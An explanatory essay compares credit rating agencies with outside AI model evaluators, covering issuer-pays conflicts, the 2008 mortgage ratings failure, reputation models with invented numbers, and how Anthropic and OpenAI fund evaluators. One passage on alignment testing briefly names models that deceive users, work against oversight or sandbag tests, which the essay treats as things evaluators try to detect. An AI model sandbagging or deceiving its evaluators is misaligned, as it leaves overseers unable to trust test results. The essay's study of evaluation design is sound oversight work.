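# Credit rating agencies and AI model evaluators: where the comparison holds and where it fails

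## What are credit rating agencies and AI model evaluators, and why are they compared?

A credit rating agency (or rater) is a firm that publishes graded opinions on how likely a borrower or a security is to default (miss payments that are due). Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. An AI model evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its claims about their safety. Raters have existed for more than a century, while evaluators began testing the most capable models before release only around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Their methods have little in common, but they are compared because both stand between a company that knows its own product well and outsiders who do not, and because the company under examination often picks and pays the examiner.

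Before 2008, the usual answer to worries about that position was that raters had to protect their reputations, because a rater whose grades proved worthless would lose its customers. That answer turned out to be wrong, or at least not enough, in mortgage finance, and critics of how AI companies hire outside testers now expect the same failure in AI evaluation.

### Ratings and who pays for them

A company or government that borrows by selling bonds may have thousands of lenders, few of whom could study its accounts. A credit rating agency studies them once and publishes a letter grade. On the S&P scale, AAA is the top grade, BBB- is the lowest that counts as "investment grade", and D means the borrower has defaulted. The grade is an estimate of how likely the borrower is to repay, so one AAA default does not prove that the agency was careless. A better grade lets the issuer (the company,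 government or bank that sells the security) borrow at lower interest, and the law allows some investors to hold only securities above a certain grade.

For their first sixty years or so, credit rating agencies made their money from investors. John Moody published ratings of railway bonds in 1909 and sold them in manuals. Around 1970 the agencies began to charge issuers instead. A common explanation is that photocopiers let subscribers pass the ratings on to people who had not paid. The collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 also left investors nervous about company debt, and issuers keen to reassure them. Copying is still a problem. A rating is a public good in the economic sense that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. In *Ratings Reform*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2011) gives this as a reason why the agencies cannot easily go back to charging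 subscribers.

The prevailing arrangement since then has been issuer-pays, in which the party that wants the grade chooses the rater and pays the fee. This creates an obvious conflict of interest. Coffee notes that the failure of 2007 and 2008 lay largely in structured finance. The conflict did no comparable damage in ordinary company bonds.

### How a pool of mortgages became AAA securities

Structured finance means pooling loans and dividing the income into slices of different risk. For example, a bank might buy 500 mortgages of $200,000 each, $100 million in total, and sell investors three slices of the repayments. The bottom slice bears the first losses, the middle slice bears losses only after the bottom slice is gone, and the senior slice bears losses only after both are gone.

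| Slice | Size | Begins to lose when the pool's losses pass | Worth nothing when they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (AAA) | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Middle (a lower grade) | $15 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Bottom (no grade) | $5 million | zero | $5 million |

Suppose a repossessed house sells for half of what its owner owed. If one borrower in ten defaults, the pool loses $5 million, the bottom slice is worthless and everyone else is paid in full. The senior slice is safe until four borrowers in ten have defaulted. This is how a rater could give the top grade to most of a pool of doubtful mortgages. In a typical deal of the boom years, 80 to 95 per cent of the pool was rated AAA. The grade depended on a forecast that defaults on such a scale would not happen all at once.

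A second round of slicing made the ratings depend far more on that forecast. Banks bought the middle slices of many pools, combined them and sliced the new pool in the same way, creating a product called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO might be made of a hundred middle slices like the one in the table, again with an AAA grade on the top 80 per cent. Its AAA investors start to lose money once the middle slices have lost a fifth of their value, or $3 million each. Each mortgage pool has then lost $8 million, which takes only 16 defaults in every hundred loans. Few pools will lose that much if house prices fall in one city, but all of them may do so together if prices fall across the whole country. By the time 40 borrowers in every hundred have defaulted, the AAA slice of the CDO is worth nothing, while the AAA slices of the original pools have lost nothing.

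Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis. At a hearing in April 2010, the chairman of the investigations subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee said the three big raters' combined yearly revenue had grown from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, with most of the increase coming from complex securities.

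### What became of the AAA grades

The loans in the pools kept getting worse, but the raters did not adjust their grades to match. Coffee reproduces figures showing that the share of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) with little or no documentation rose from 28.5 per cent in 2001 to 50.8 per cent in 2006. The share that were interest-only, meaning that the borrower at first repays none of the sum owed, rose from zero to 22.8 per cent.

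In 2006 Moody's rated $869 billion of mortgage securities AAA, and 83 per cent of them were later downgraded. Phil Angelides, chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gave those figures at a June 2010 hearing covered in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. He added that Moody's had rated more than 30 mortgage securities AAA every working day in 2006. Downgrades rose sharply from the middle of 2007. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, counts more than 2,000 in November 2007 alone, and more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities over the whole episode. Some 500 slices fell by more than ten steps, enough to take a security from AAA to below investment grade. A downgrade is a change of opinion rather than a loss, but many securities also defaulted. By one estimate that Coffee cites, 36 per cent of CDOs built on American asset-backed securities had done so by July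 2008. In its final conclusions of January 2011, the commission called the three rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", arguing that banks could not have sold the securities without their approval.

People close to the events disagree about the cause. Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, told the commission that neither his firm nor most regulators had fully anticipated how fast the housing market would deteriorate. Warren Buffett, whose company was the largest shareholder in Moody's, said that the whole American public had made the same mistake. Former Moody's managers, in testimony published by HuffPost, said that the firm had put market share ahead of accuracy. The comparison with AI evaluators depends on these managers being at least partly right, because if the agencies were merely bad forecasters, the way they earned their fees holds no warning for anyone else.

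### What an AI model evaluator does

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test their own models and usually publish the results in a document called a system card. Outside evaluators add to this work or check it. The fullest developer account is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and most of the examples below come from it.

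Capability tests measure what a model can do, especially where the ability could be dangerous. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. SecureBio, which works on biological risk, tests practical knowledge of virology. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders measure, among other things, how well the model could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI has also invited panels of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

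Evaluators also test safeguards, the measures that stop a model from answering dangerous requests, because a capability is less alarming if safeguards reliably block its misuse. OpenAI gave its biological and cybersecurity testers versions of its models with and without these measures. Alignment tests check whether a model deceives its users, works against human oversight or pursues hidden aims. For these tests, some testers could see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This reasoning may contain the only signs of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

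Sometimes the evaluator runs few or no tests and instead reviews the developer's own risk report, or the experiments behind it, to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. OpenAI used reviewers in this way for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Because someone might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI tried such retraining itself, which took computing power and expertise that few outsiders have. Outside reviewers examined the method and results for several weeks. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

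An AI model evaluation may produce a summary in the developer's system card, a long report under the evaluator's own name, or a set of recommendations to the developer. Evaluators don't issue a grade like AAA, and they have no common scale that would let a reader compare one evaluator's verdict with another's.

Evaluators are mainly nonprofits, such as METR; commercial firms, such as Irregular, which assessed GPT-5's cyberattack abilities; and government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with some of the access that employees have. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture, one of the larger businesses now entering the field. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*,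 Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe these moves and a newer institution, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government approves to check AI developers or systems against set standards. In September 2026 California passed a law for approving such bodies. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

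### Who makes the comparison, and why

Critics of developer-paid verification are the quickest to bring up credit rating agencies. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) addresses proposals under which the state would license IVOs and developers would typically choose and pay them. Weil argues that a verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and that a developer able to choose among verifiers will pick the most lenient. Supporters of the proposals expect competition to raise standards, but Weil expects it to lower them, as it did when issuers shopped for favourable credit ratings. The supporters reply that the government can revoke a lax verifier's licence. Weil answers that a government able to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments would have had little need to delegate the work. Weil's argument rests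 on incentives and the rating agencies' history, not on any known instance of a lenient AI evaluation.

Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation, give the same account of the rating agencies as Weil but propose a different solution. Weil would replace the verifiers with insurers. Kalkar and colleagues would keep the verifiers but have them hired through a common fund that the companies pay into, instead of by the developers.

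A second group of writers draws on the law of financial markets, where auditors and raters are called "gatekeepers". In the classical theory, a gatekeeper is a private party that can stop a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. If a company needs an auditor's signature to sell shares, for example, the auditor can block the sale by refusing to sign. This power is greater when the law requires the signature. The gatekeeper also has less to gain from the misconduct than the client does, and more to lose. Over many engagements it builds up reputational capital, the trust that makes its approval worth paying for, and it would risk all of that for a single fee if it helped one client cheat.

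Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, extends the term "gatekeeper" to firms that monitor, validate or certify compliance for companies that build or use AI. She sorts them into three groups: established auditors and law firms, specialist newcomers, and bodies that work under public accreditation. Most of her examples, such as a bank that has its lending model tested for discrimination, have little to do with catastrophic risk. METR and Irregular would come closest to the newcomers, which she says have not yet built the reputational capital of the older firms. She is also more exploratory than the critics. She asks which lessons from finance carry over to AI, and concludes that at least one, a proposal to hold gatekeepers liable even when they were not negligent, does not.

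Some scholars doubt that "gatekeeper" was ever the right word for credit rating agencies. Coffee describes two groups of scholars. The first sees the agencies as firms that pledge their reputations, blames conflicts of interest for the trouble, and wants to reduce those conflicts. The second sees them mainly as holders of a regulatory licence, meaning that their ratings have value because the law requires them, whether or not they are accurate. This group blames regulators for making ratings compulsory for many investors and wants them to stop. Coffee sides with the first group. The dispute also applies to AI, because an evaluator could have the agencies' conflict of interest without their regulatory licence, or could acquire the licence later.

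So the single comparison contains several, and an evaluator may resemble a rater in one respect and differ in the next:

- Issuers chose and paid their raters. Do developers pay evaluators in the same way, and can they go in for ratings shopping, which means seeking several opinions and publishing only the most favourable?
- Moody's had shareholders to satisfy. Many evaluators are nonprofits or public bodies, which may remove the motive for a lenient verdict (one more favourable than the evidence supports) or may only replace it with another.
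- A few large banks brought the raters much of their mortgage business. How far do evaluators depend on a few developers, for money and for access to the models?
- Investors relied on ratings, in some cases because the law told them to. Who relies on an AI evaluation, and what happens once a law demands one?
- Mortgage defaults exposed the bad ratings within a year or two. What would expose a bad evaluation, and how long would it take?
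- The raters outlived the crisis and still had customers to lose. After a catastrophe caused by AI there might be no market left to punish the evaluator, and the evaluator might be judgment-proof, unable to pay for the harm and so hardly deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

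## When does reputation keep a rater honest?

A rater paid by issuers may still have a good reason to be honest. Once investors stop believing its grades, issuers have no reason to buy them. Standard & Poor's wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, in 2002 that the value of its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence" in its ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) quotes this statement as an example of how reputation enters a rater's decisions.

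A single fee also looks too small to be worth risking a rater's reputation. The issuer of a $200 million company bond would typically pay $80,000 to $100,000 for a rating, according to a survey of research by Jeon and Lovo (2013), *Credit Rating Industry*. Moody's made a net profit of $701 million in 2007, so one such fee was less than a seven-thousandth of its profit that year.

That comparison weighs a single fee against the whole firm, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. A rater that relaxes its standards for a type of security collects fees on every deal that the lower standards bring in, for as long as the boom lasts. The loss is uncertain, because somebody has to discover that the grade was wrong and customers then have to leave. They may not leave if the law obliges them to hold rated securities or if the other raters were just as lax. And a manager whose bonus depends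 on this year's revenue may not care about a loss five years later.

### The reputation condition

A single inequality can hold all of these requirements. It is a simplification, and none of the economists discussed below uses it in this form. Honesty pays if

g ≤ q · s · λ · δ^T · V

The left-hand side, g, is what the rater gains from a lenient verdict, including any later business the leniency attracts. The right-hand side is its expected loss. V is the value today of all its future business, q is the chance that anyone discovers the error, s is the chance that a market still exists to react, and λ is the share of the business that then leaves. The term δ^T discounts the loss for a delay of T years. If δ is 0.9, a loss one year away counts for 90 per cent of its size and a loss two years away for 81 per cent.

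The terms on the right are multiplied together, so the product is small if any one of them is very small. For example, even a rater with an enormous business risks nothing by issuing a false grade that nobody can ever detect.

The table shows three cases, all with δ at 0.9 and V at 20. The unit is the gain from one lenient grade on an ordinary bond, so V is worth two such gains a year for ever. Every number is invented to illustrate which term determines the result.

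| | Ordinary corporate bonds | Structured finance in a boom | Unpaid AI evaluator judging catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from leniency (g) | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of discovery (q) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a market remains (s) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Share of business lost (λ) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Delay in years (T) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected loss | 4.86 | 1.31 | 0.11 |
| Does honesty pay? | Yes | No | No |

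For corporate bonds, the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.81 × 20, or 4.86, which is nearly five times the gain. Honesty would still be the rater's better choice if the chance of discovery fell to one in seven.

In structured finance the gain has tripled to 3 and the expected loss has dropped to 1.31. Better detection alone would not close the gap. Certain discovery would raise the expected loss to only 2.62, and immediate discovery would raise it to only 2.00. The rater would do better by being honest if it stood to lose 46 per cent of its business instead of 20, or if the gain fell back to that from an ordinary bond. So in this case the outcome depends on the size of the gain and on whether customers would leave.

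There is some reason to think that few clients would have left the big rating agencies. Jeon and Lovo observe that the agencies remained very powerful after the crisis even though they had lost their reputational capital. Moody's, S&P and Fitch held roughly 40, 40 and 15 per cent of the market, so a disgusted client had few alternatives. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, by contrast, collapsed after its client Enron failed. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) give this as their example of severe punishment in a revised version of their paper, and they note that nothing similar happened to the raters.

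Bad ratings were also harder to detect in structured finance, at least until the defaults began. A company's bond generally has all the company's assets behind it, and analysts can check the grade against published accounts. *Believe Only What You See*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, points out that the prospectus of a structured product often contained only scanty, aggregated information about the loans in the pool. Outsiders who doubted an AAA grade therefore had little information to check it against.

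In the AI case the evaluator takes no fee, and the gain of 0.2 stands for something like the developer's goodwill. This gain is a fifteenth of the one in structured finance, but the evaluator still does better by being lenient than by being honest, because the expected loss is close to zero. Most lenient verdicts about catastrophic risk would never be exposed, since usually no catastrophe follows, and an event that did expose one might also destroy the market that was supposed to react.

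This last result is fragile. If the chance of discovery rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the expected loss would double to 0.22 and honesty would be the better choice. Halving the gain would have the same effect. The result also depends heavily on what the evaluator is judging. If the same evaluator reports on whether a safeguard blocks dangerous requests, thousands of users will test its claim after release. With q at 0.5 and s at 1, the expected loss is 3.6, eighteen times the gain. Reputation could therefore reliably keep an evaluator honest about safeguards but not about catastrophe.

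The inequality treats the value of a good reputation as fixed and leaves out how a rater earns one. Two formal models that economists developed in response to the mortgage crisis describe in more detail where the gain comes from and how investors react.

### When complex products bring in most of the money

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, ask whether concern for reputation is enough to discipline rating agencies, as the agencies say in their defence. In the model, as Jeon and Lovo describe it, there is one rater, which is either committed or opportunistic. A committed rater always tells the truth and does not care about profit. An opportunistic rater publishes whatever grade will earn it the most over time. Investors cannot see which type the rater is, and its reputation is the probability they give to its being committed.

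The rater examines one project after another. If it gives a low grade, investors do not finance the project and the rater earns no fee. A high grade earns a fee, which is larger when investors are more confident that the rater is committed. Investors then watch how the project turns out and revise their opinion of the rater. An opportunistic rater examining a bad project has to choose between earning a fee now and protecting the reputation that raises its future fees.

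Mathis and colleagues prove that reputation keeps this rater honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the rater will be too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time.

A better reputation can lead to worse behaviour because investors' trust sets the price of a high grade, so a false one sells for the most when they trust the rater most. Bolton and colleagues describe a cycle in which the rater builds its reputation through accurate grades and later uses it to sell inflated ones. A long record of honesty therefore doesn't guarantee that a rater will stay honest. In the American case, such a record may have been part of the problem, because decades of sound bond ratings made an AAA grade on a pool of doubtful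 mortgages worth buying.

Income from other business helps because it gives the rater more to lose without increasing what it gains by lying. In the invented structured finance case, honesty would be more profitable than lying if V were about 46 instead of 20. But this works only if a scandal over complex products also drives away the customers for simple ones. After 2008, investors could reasonably have decided that the agencies were bad at rating mortgages but still good at rating company bonds, where, as Coffee noted, the conflict of interest had done no comparable damage. In that case, the outside income would never have been at risk.

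Mathis and colleagues show that the proportion of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote, other things being equal. Their model predicts this trend, but honest but optimistic raters would have produced it too. According to research that Jeon and Lovo cite, Fitch's rating model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and would have broken down if prices fell by 2 per cent. A rater that believed such a model could have given AAA ratings in good faith.

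Other evidence is harder to explain in that way. Bolton and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who found that raters often adjusted their own models' results before settling on a grade, and tended to adjust them upward. If analysts were overruling the models for good reasons, one would expect adjustments in both directions. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". One message proves little about the industry, but it suggests that somebody inside it knew standards had slipped.

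Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) build their own model of reputation in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* and also find that raters inflate ratings more when the assets are relatively complex.

### When most of the audience is trusting

The rater in *The Credit Ratings Game* maximises profit and has no hidden type, but investors differ. Sophisticated investors understand that the rater has a motive to inflate its grades, while trusting investors take the grades at face value. Trusting investors need not be stupid, since a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns, or whose rules require only a good grade, has little reason to look further.

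An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose a security pays $20, or nothing if it defaults. Half of these securities are good and never default, while the other half are bad and default half the time, so an unrated one is worth $15 on average. The rater's tests are right 80% of the time, so a good report raises the security's value to $18 for investors who believe it. Each investor buys one unit of an unrated security, or two units of one they believe is good. The issuer sees the report before deciding whether to pay for it, and never pays for a bad report.

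Suppose there are 100 investors, 60 of them trusting. Without a rating, the issuer sells 100 units at $15 and takes in $1,500. If the rater gives everything a good report, the sophisticated investors learn nothing and refuse to pay $18. The trusting investors buy 120 units at that price, for $2,160. The rater can charge the issuer up to the difference, $660.

The rater has to weigh this gain against the risk of exposure. When its tests show that a security is bad, there is an 80 per cent chance that they are right, and a bad security has a 50 per cent chance of default, so the chance that a default exposes an inflated grade is 40 per cent. If exposure would cost the rater future profits worth $2,000, inflating a grade costs it $800 on average. Inflating earns it at most $660, so it stays honest.

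Two changes can lead the rater to inflate its ratings, and a boom tends to bring both. If the number of trusting investors rises from 60 to 70, the rater can charge up to $1,020, which exceeds the $800 expected cost of exposure. If the number stays at 60 but bad securities now default only one time in four, the most it can charge falls to $530, because an unrated security is worth more, but the expected cost of exposure falls further, to $400. In either case inflating ratings is profitable, although the rater is no greedier than before and its future business is worth just as much.

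The rater inflates its ratings when its fee is greater than e × p × ρ, where e is the accuracy of its tests, p is the chance that a bad security defaults and ρ is the value of its future profits. This is the reputation condition with q = e × p, s = λ = 1 and any delay already counted in ρ. The punishment is as harsh as it could be, because investors ignore a rater for good once they catch it lying. Bolton and colleagues also assume that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the rater lied or was unlucky. They call this assumption "somewhat extreme" and concede that in practice it is difficult to know. If detection were weaker or the punishment milder, honesty would be profitable less often than in their model.

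Bolton and colleagues find that more accurate tests can make a rater either more or less honest. They make it more likely that a false grade will end in a default and expose the rater, but they also make trusting investors willing to pay more for a good report.

Most of their analysis takes the value of future profits as given. In an extension, that value comes from a second round of ratings. The rater always inflates in the second round because it has no reputation left to protect afterwards. In the first round, it is honest only if the second matters more to it than the first. They liken this to a boom, in which the rater has much to protect at the start, when most of the profits lie ahead, but little towards the end. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality Over the Business Cycle*, likewise argue that the value of a reputation depends on factors that change with the economy, such as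 fee income, default rates and competition for analysts.

The evidence that standards fell as the boom went on is less clear than the theory. In 2009 Bolton and colleagues described a study of mortgage securities by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery as finding no overall, systematic decline in rating standards. A year later they cited the same researchers as showing that ratings were least accurate at the peak of the boom. Both can be true because ratings based on fixed standards become less accurate as loans get worse. A rater may therefore become less accurate by failing to tighten its standards, without having decided to cheat.

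Some economists think reputation works better than all this suggests. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, reject the common story that ratings lost their value when issuers began to pay for them. In their model, reputation ensures that grades reflect sound assessments. Evidence from outside the mortgage market supports this view. According to a study that Jeon and Lovo cite, when S&P began to rate insurers, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best, which had previously been the only firm rating them. As a newcomer that had to build a reputation in that market, S&P apparently expected to profit more from strict ratings than from lenient ones.

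These results are closer to the pessimistic models than they seem. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, too, a rater is honest if few enough investors are trusting or if its future business is valuable enough. Reputation can work in both sets of models, and the dispute is over how often markets meet the conditions. The mortgage market of 2006 seems not to have met them, since complex products were bringing in most of the raters' new revenue and many buyers looked only at the grade.

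### Which of these conditions an AI evaluator may lack

In both models, the rater is paid only if it gives a good grade. An evaluator that charges nothing, or charges the same whatever it finds, does not have this incentive to inflate grades. But in the models the prospect of future fees also keeps the rater honest, so an evaluator without fees has less to lose. For the unpaid evaluator in the table, V would have to come from continued access to AI models, grants and the respect of other researchers. Setting V at 20, the same as for a profitable rater, was generous. At 5, the expected loss would be less than 0.03.

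Bolton and colleagues consider a rater that collects a flat fee in advance, whatever grade it gives. It has no reason to inflate grades, but if nobody can check how carefully it works, it has no reason to work carefully either. An AI evaluator paid this way could run a short, shallow test that finds nothing alarming, and readers of its report could not easily tell this from a thorough test of a safe model.

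Some evaluators may be like the committed rater in Mathis and colleagues' model, which always tells the truth. People who join an evaluator because they are afraid of what AI might do have a strong motive to report bad news, and the reputation condition is irrelevant to anyone who would be honest even if it lost them money. But outsiders will have difficulty identifying a committed evaluator, because an opportunistic one behaves the same way until it has more to gain from leniency.

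For reputation to keep a rater honest, the rater must also do repeated business with visible results. Investors learn about a rater by comparing its grades with the defaults that follow, and the big agencies regularly give them new grades to compare. An AI evaluator may examine only a handful of important models in a year. If its verdicts concern catastrophes that have never happened, people have no outcomes to compare them with.

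With so little feedback, an evaluator could go wrong even without a financial motive. Jeon and Lovo summarise a model by Mariano in which the rater wants only to look accurate. If it is unsure of its own tests and almost everyone expects the borrower to repay, it ignores its findings and gives the expected grade. The same could happen with AI. Suppose most people think the next model is very unlikely to cause a disaster. An evaluator with one worrying but uncertain result will probably look wrong if it reports the result, so it has a reason to play it down.

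Being new also makes it harder for a rater to stay honest. In a model by Jeon and Lovo, an established rater with no competitors can commit itself to telling the truth if it is patient enough. A newcomer that has to reach a certain level of reputation within a fixed time cannot credibly make that commitment, and the public never learns how accurate its information is. An evaluator that must prove its worth before its funding runs out would be in much the same position. S&P was strict with insurers even though it was new to that market, but it was already rich and well known, so it could wait.

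Finally, the reputation models assume an audience that changes its mind and whose opinion matters to the client. Under issuer-pays, investors pay the rater nothing, but they can punish it because issuers have no use for a grade that investors ignore. An AI developer can sell a model whether or not anyone believes the evaluator, unless customers, insurers or governments base their decisions on the verdict. Without such decisions, an evaluator that loses the public's trust may lose very little business. Those who rely on the verdict but can't judge the tests for themselves resemble Bolton and colleagues' trusting investors, and a lenient verdict is worth more when there are more of them. At present, the closest readers of an evaluator's report are probably other AI researchers, who can follow its methods and criticise them in public. They are much more demanding than the pension managers were,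 but they don't decide whether the model goes on sale.

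## Do AI developers pay their evaluators as bond issuers pay raters?

In the models of reputation, a rater earns its fee only when it gives a good grade. The ideal test of whether such fees bias ratings would change who pays a rater and keep everything else the same. Something close to that happened in the 1970s, when Standard & Poor's stopped charging investors and began charging issuers.

### Evidence from a rater that changed its customers

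Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012). Both firms rated many of the same bonds in the years between, and *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, the 2012 paper, compares their ratings. While S&P still charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Once it charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

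The comparison with Moody's matters because S&P's grades might have risen for a reason unrelated to who paid for them. If companies in general had become safer in 1974, for example, Moody's grades would have risen too, and the gap between the two agencies' grades would have stayed the same.

Jiang and colleagues find that S&P's grades rose only where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect a higher fee or because the borrower was weaker. A weak borrower has more to gain from a generous grade, and there is more room for argument about what it deserves. Higher grades are not necessarily worse, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974 or may have copied its rival's methods along with its prices. But under either explanation, grades should have risen for every kind of bond.

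Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, studied a change in the opposite direction, the arrival of a rival paid by investors, the Egan-Jones Rating Company. Egan-Jones began to cover different firms at different times, and Xia compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after that coverage began. S&P's grades followed the firm's credit risk more closely afterwards. The market also reacted more strongly when S&P changed a grade, according to a digest of the study, CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014).

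Issuers still paid S&P, but its risk of embarrassment had probably grown. If a second rater publishes a lower grade for the same firm, a flattering grade from S&P stands out long before any default, which raises the chance of discovery in the reputation condition. However, Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover, and its subscribers may have asked about firms that were already in trouble, which S&P might have watched more carefully anyway.

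Investors in corporate bonds can also partly protect themselves. Badoer, Demiroglu and James find in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demand a higher yield when the issuer-paid grade is better than the investor-paid one, so an issuer benefits less from paying for a flattering grade.

### Why fees alone do not explain 2008

By 2007, S&P had been charging the issuers of company bonds for 33 years, and those ratings did not collapse. Issuer fees alone therefore cannot explain the failure.

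Modern defenders of issuer-pays argue that it is the best arrangement available. When the issuer pays, everyone can see the grade for free, including small investors who would never have subscribed. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, compares issuer-pays with investor-paid and government-sponsored ratings and concludes that issuer-pays gives the market a stronger and less biased signal despite the conflict of interest. The paper also points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs.

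That last fact is only partly reassuring, because it concerns the order of the grades and not their level. As an invented example, suppose investors expect 1 per cent of AAA securities to default within ten years, 5 per cent of BBB securities and 20 per cent of B securities. If the true figures are 20, 50 and 80 per cent, the rater has put the securities in the right order, but buyers of the AAA ones have suffered twenty times as many defaults as they expected. The complaint about 2006 was mainly that so many securities were graded AAA at all.

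The record of investor-paid ratings gives the defenders better evidence. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three issuer-paid raters on company bonds and finds that neither way of paying produces stricter or more accurate grades. S&P was both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Since issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, something other than the source of income must matter a good deal.

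Investors can also want a bond's rating to be too high, because regulators make many of them hold more capital, a cushion against losses, when they own lower-rated bonds. A generous rating lets them earn a risky bond's higher yield without holding the extra capital. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones tends to upgrade bonds that offer a higher yield, as one would expect if it were obliging such investors. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) likewise suggests that investors' preferences are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from the rated company's own investors can counteract the bias.

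These findings are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues. A fee biases the verdict towards what the payer wants, especially when the fee is large and the right answer is uncertain. Rating mortgage securities involved large fees and uncertain answers, while rating ordinary company bonds mostly involved neither. How much a developer's payment biases an AI evaluation therefore depends on what the developer wants from the verdict, how much the evaluator stands to earn, and whether anyone else is checking the same claim.

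### What Anthropic pays for

Published AI evaluations, like published ratings, are free to read, so few readers have a reason to pay for them. The developer is the only party that certainly wants the evaluation done and has the money to fund it.

The largest arrangement so far is between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. Faculty's staff will work inside Anthropic, where they will try to make models misbehave, assess the models' alignment and test the models' safeguards.

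Each company expects to spend $1 billion, or about $200 million a year, on building up the field. That figure is not a fee, and it does not show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture for evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by the technology news site The Next Web, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The arrangement is issuer-pays in the basic sense that the developer chooses and pays its examiner.

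Anthropic wrote in the announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer the money to come from a pool or from governments, and that it is paying directly because neither source exists yet. By saying this, Anthropic has at least warned readers about the conflict of interest, which bond issuers had little reason to do, but the warning does not change Accenture's incentives.

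Accenture's $1 billion investment in an evaluation business could make its evaluations more rigorous or more lenient. The firm has a lot to lose if nobody believes its reports, but it can recover the money only if developers keep hiring it, and so far there are very few developers to hire it.

Anthropic has other evaluators besides Accenture. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four weeks later, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and that SecureBio was also working as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The requirements Anthropic set out for evaluators include independence, which includes holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially.

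### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's general policy, which it published in November 2025, is to offer payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline. The payment can be money, credits for using its models, or both. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results.

This last rule removes the worst feature of the issuer-pays model, a fee that depends on a favorable result. OpenAI pays an assessor the same whether the findings are favorable or unfavorable, at least for that job.

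An evaluator paid a flat fee may still lose money by publishing bad findings, because the developer may be less likely to renew the contract. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator earns $1 million a year from one developer, with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each year. A renewed contract is then worth $10 million on average over its remaining life, ignoring interest. If an alarming report would lower the chance of the next renewal to 60 per cent, publishing it would cost the evaluator an average of 30 per cent of $10 million, or $3 million, which is three times the yearly fee. The contract could still truthfully state that no payment depends on the findings. The cost would be zero if the developer were just as likely to renew after bad news.

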